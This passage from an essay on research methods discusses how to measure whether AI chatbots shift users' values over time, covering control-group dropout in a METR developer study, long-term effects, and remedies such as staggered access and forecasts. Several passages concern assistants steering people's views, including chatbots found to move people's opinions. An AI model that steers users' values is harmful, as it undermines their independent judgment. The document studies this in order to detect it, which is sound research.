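An experiment needs people who will accept being in the control group. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes how it became difficult to get developers to accept this in its studies of software development. In early 2025, it found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It began a second experiment that August with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

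More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. One developer told METR they avoided listing tasks that would take them 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Some also left tasks unfinished after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks they had to do without it.

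The raw results suggest that AI now saves time. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI were the most likely to be missing. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed to developers' reluctance to take part.

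The same thing could happen in an experiment on values. Suppose a chatbot shifts 20% of its users by 0.8 points and the other 80% by 0.2. The average shift is 0.32. If the first group won't give up the chatbot and so never joins, the experiment will measure a shift of 0.2. That result is correct for the people who took part, but it leaves out those whose values the chatbot affects most. If they join but drop out when assigned to the control group, the two groups are no longer similar, and the estimate could be too high or too low.

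The developers were giving up a tool that speeds up their work, and people may find it easier to go without a chatbot for a week while they think about their values. But it may be much harder for the people Sharma and colleagues describe as emotionally attached to an AI or dependent on it.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or giving all developers the same tasks. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each works entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers could then no longer keep particular tasks from being done without AI, but METR expects that even more of them would refuse to join. Researchers studying values could pay people to spend a weekend without AI, but that is a short time to reconsider what matters in life.

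### Reflection that takes years

Most of the experiments on AI lasted between a few minutes and a few weeks, while the reflection Yudkowsky imagined could take decades. Even Hackenburg and colleagues' longer follow-up measured the effect of single conversations.

What happens over a longer period depends on whether shifts fade before the next conversation. Suppose each weekly conversation moves someone by 0.3 points, and a share *p* of the total shift survives until the following week. The shift eventually levels off at

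0.3 / (1 − p).

This is 0.6 if half survives and 3.0 if 90% survives. An experiment with one conversation and a questionnaire immediately after it would record 0.3 in both cases. Repeating the questionnaire a week later would reveal *p*. However, the formula also assumes that the fiftieth conversation has the same effect as the first, and people might grow bored with the chatbot's arguments or come to trust it more.

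Running the experiment for years is hard because a control group doesn't last. If 2% of its members drop out each month, only about 30% remain after five years. The assistant will also have changed many times by then, so the result would apply to a series of products that no longer exist.

Some changes are slower still. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argues that early experiences shape people's core values and that a society's values change as new generations replace older ones. If AI affects how teenagers form their values, the main effect may be a difference between them and their parents. Researchers could observe that difference but couldn't tell whether AI caused it, because generations differ in many other ways and no similar generation would be growing up without AI.

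### Questions people can't finish alone

More time wouldn't always help. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer Fred may have only a guess about how an AI should work. An experimenter can record that guess as Y(0), but it isn't where Fred's own reflection on the question leads. If we use it as the baseline, any change in his answer that comes from learning about AI will count as an induced shift.

Carlsmith takes this to an extreme by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with intricate machines made of something like mirrors, and can explain their appeal only as a bit like happiness. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass. He can't tell whether the other version has seen something precious or gone badly wrong, and he doubts that the question has an answer. He also asks what an ant would value if it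 knew everything. We could describe an all-knowing creature that began as an ant, but it is unclear why its wishes should count as the ant's.

People can think through most of the questions they bring to a chatbot without help, such as whether to take a job offer. Where they do need help, researchers can still compare different kinds, such as a human teacher, a book and several AIs. In Fred's case, the results would show how much his answer depends on who or what taught him. If every teacher led him to roughly the same view, the lack of an unaided path would matter less, though they might all share a mistake.

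### Partial remedies

Staggered access could make it easier to recruit a control group, because people may be more willing to wait for an AI than to give it up. Suppose 900 people want a new assistant, and a lottery decides whether they get it now, in three months or in six. For the first six months, researchers can compare people who have the assistant with people who don't. After that, everyone has it, and they can compare only longer use with shorter use. If the shift levels off after three months of use, all the groups will eventually look alike, even if the assistant has changed everyone's values. The method also works only for something new, and people who are waiting may use another AI or hear about the assistant from friends who already have it.

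Another remedy is to have people write down what they value, why, and which changes they would welcome, then seal the statement before they use the AI. This prevents them from unconsciously revising their memory of their earlier views. But a statement describes only the starting point. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. A sealed statement would show that she had changed her mind, but not whether she would have done so without the assistant or which request the assistant should follow.

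Writing the statement may also affect how the person's values change afterward. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that asking people for their preferences partly creates those preferences, and that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they were unsure beforehand. Someone who has written "family comes first" may then be less likely to change that view. The random-half test described earlier for questionnaires would measure this effect too.

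Using several AIs from different developers helps detect steering that is unique to one of them. If people who are randomly assigned to four assistants end up at 4.5, 4.5, 4.6 and 5.3, the last assistant is worth investigating. Agreement between assistants is weaker evidence that none of them steers people, because they may share a bias. Developers train their models on much of the same text, often by similar methods. This comparison would not have flagged the three chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested, although all three moved people relative to the fixed text.

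The most ambitious remedy is to have a researcher, a friend or a statistical model predict what each participant will think in three months without AI. A random half would then go without AI, and their answers would show how accurate the forecasts were. The other half would use AI, and the difference between each person's final answer and their forecast would estimate how far AI had shifted their views. Carroll and colleagues came closest to this in their work on recommenders, but they used simulated users. They suggest that if a model correctly predicts how real people behave, we can have more confidence in its estimates of their preferences.

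Suppose final scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 and forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 200 people in each group, using the forecasts reduces the standard error of the average shift from 0.10 to 0.05. But adjusting for starting scores alone would reduce it to 0.06 if they had a correlation of 0.8 with final scores. For a single person, the forecast could easily be wrong by a full point. If someone ends 0.3 points above their forecast, we learn almost nothing about the AI's effect on them. If they end 2 points above it, something unusual has probably happened, but the cause may be something other than the AI, such as a divorce.

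A missed forecast can also reflect a passing mood. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should respond to legitimate changes in people's moral preferences and may need to ignore other changes, and that telling them apart requires understanding why the preferences changed. Asking everyone again a few days later would show how much of the miss was temporary, but a lasting change could still have come from the AI, a friend or the person's own thinking.

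The forecasts must stay hidden from participants, since telling people what they will think could influence them. Accurate forecasts over three months don't show that forecasts will hold for ten years, or for people who refused to go without AI. Each new check requires a group that will go without AI for the whole period, so researchers have reason to begin the long checks while such groups are still fairly easy to recruit.
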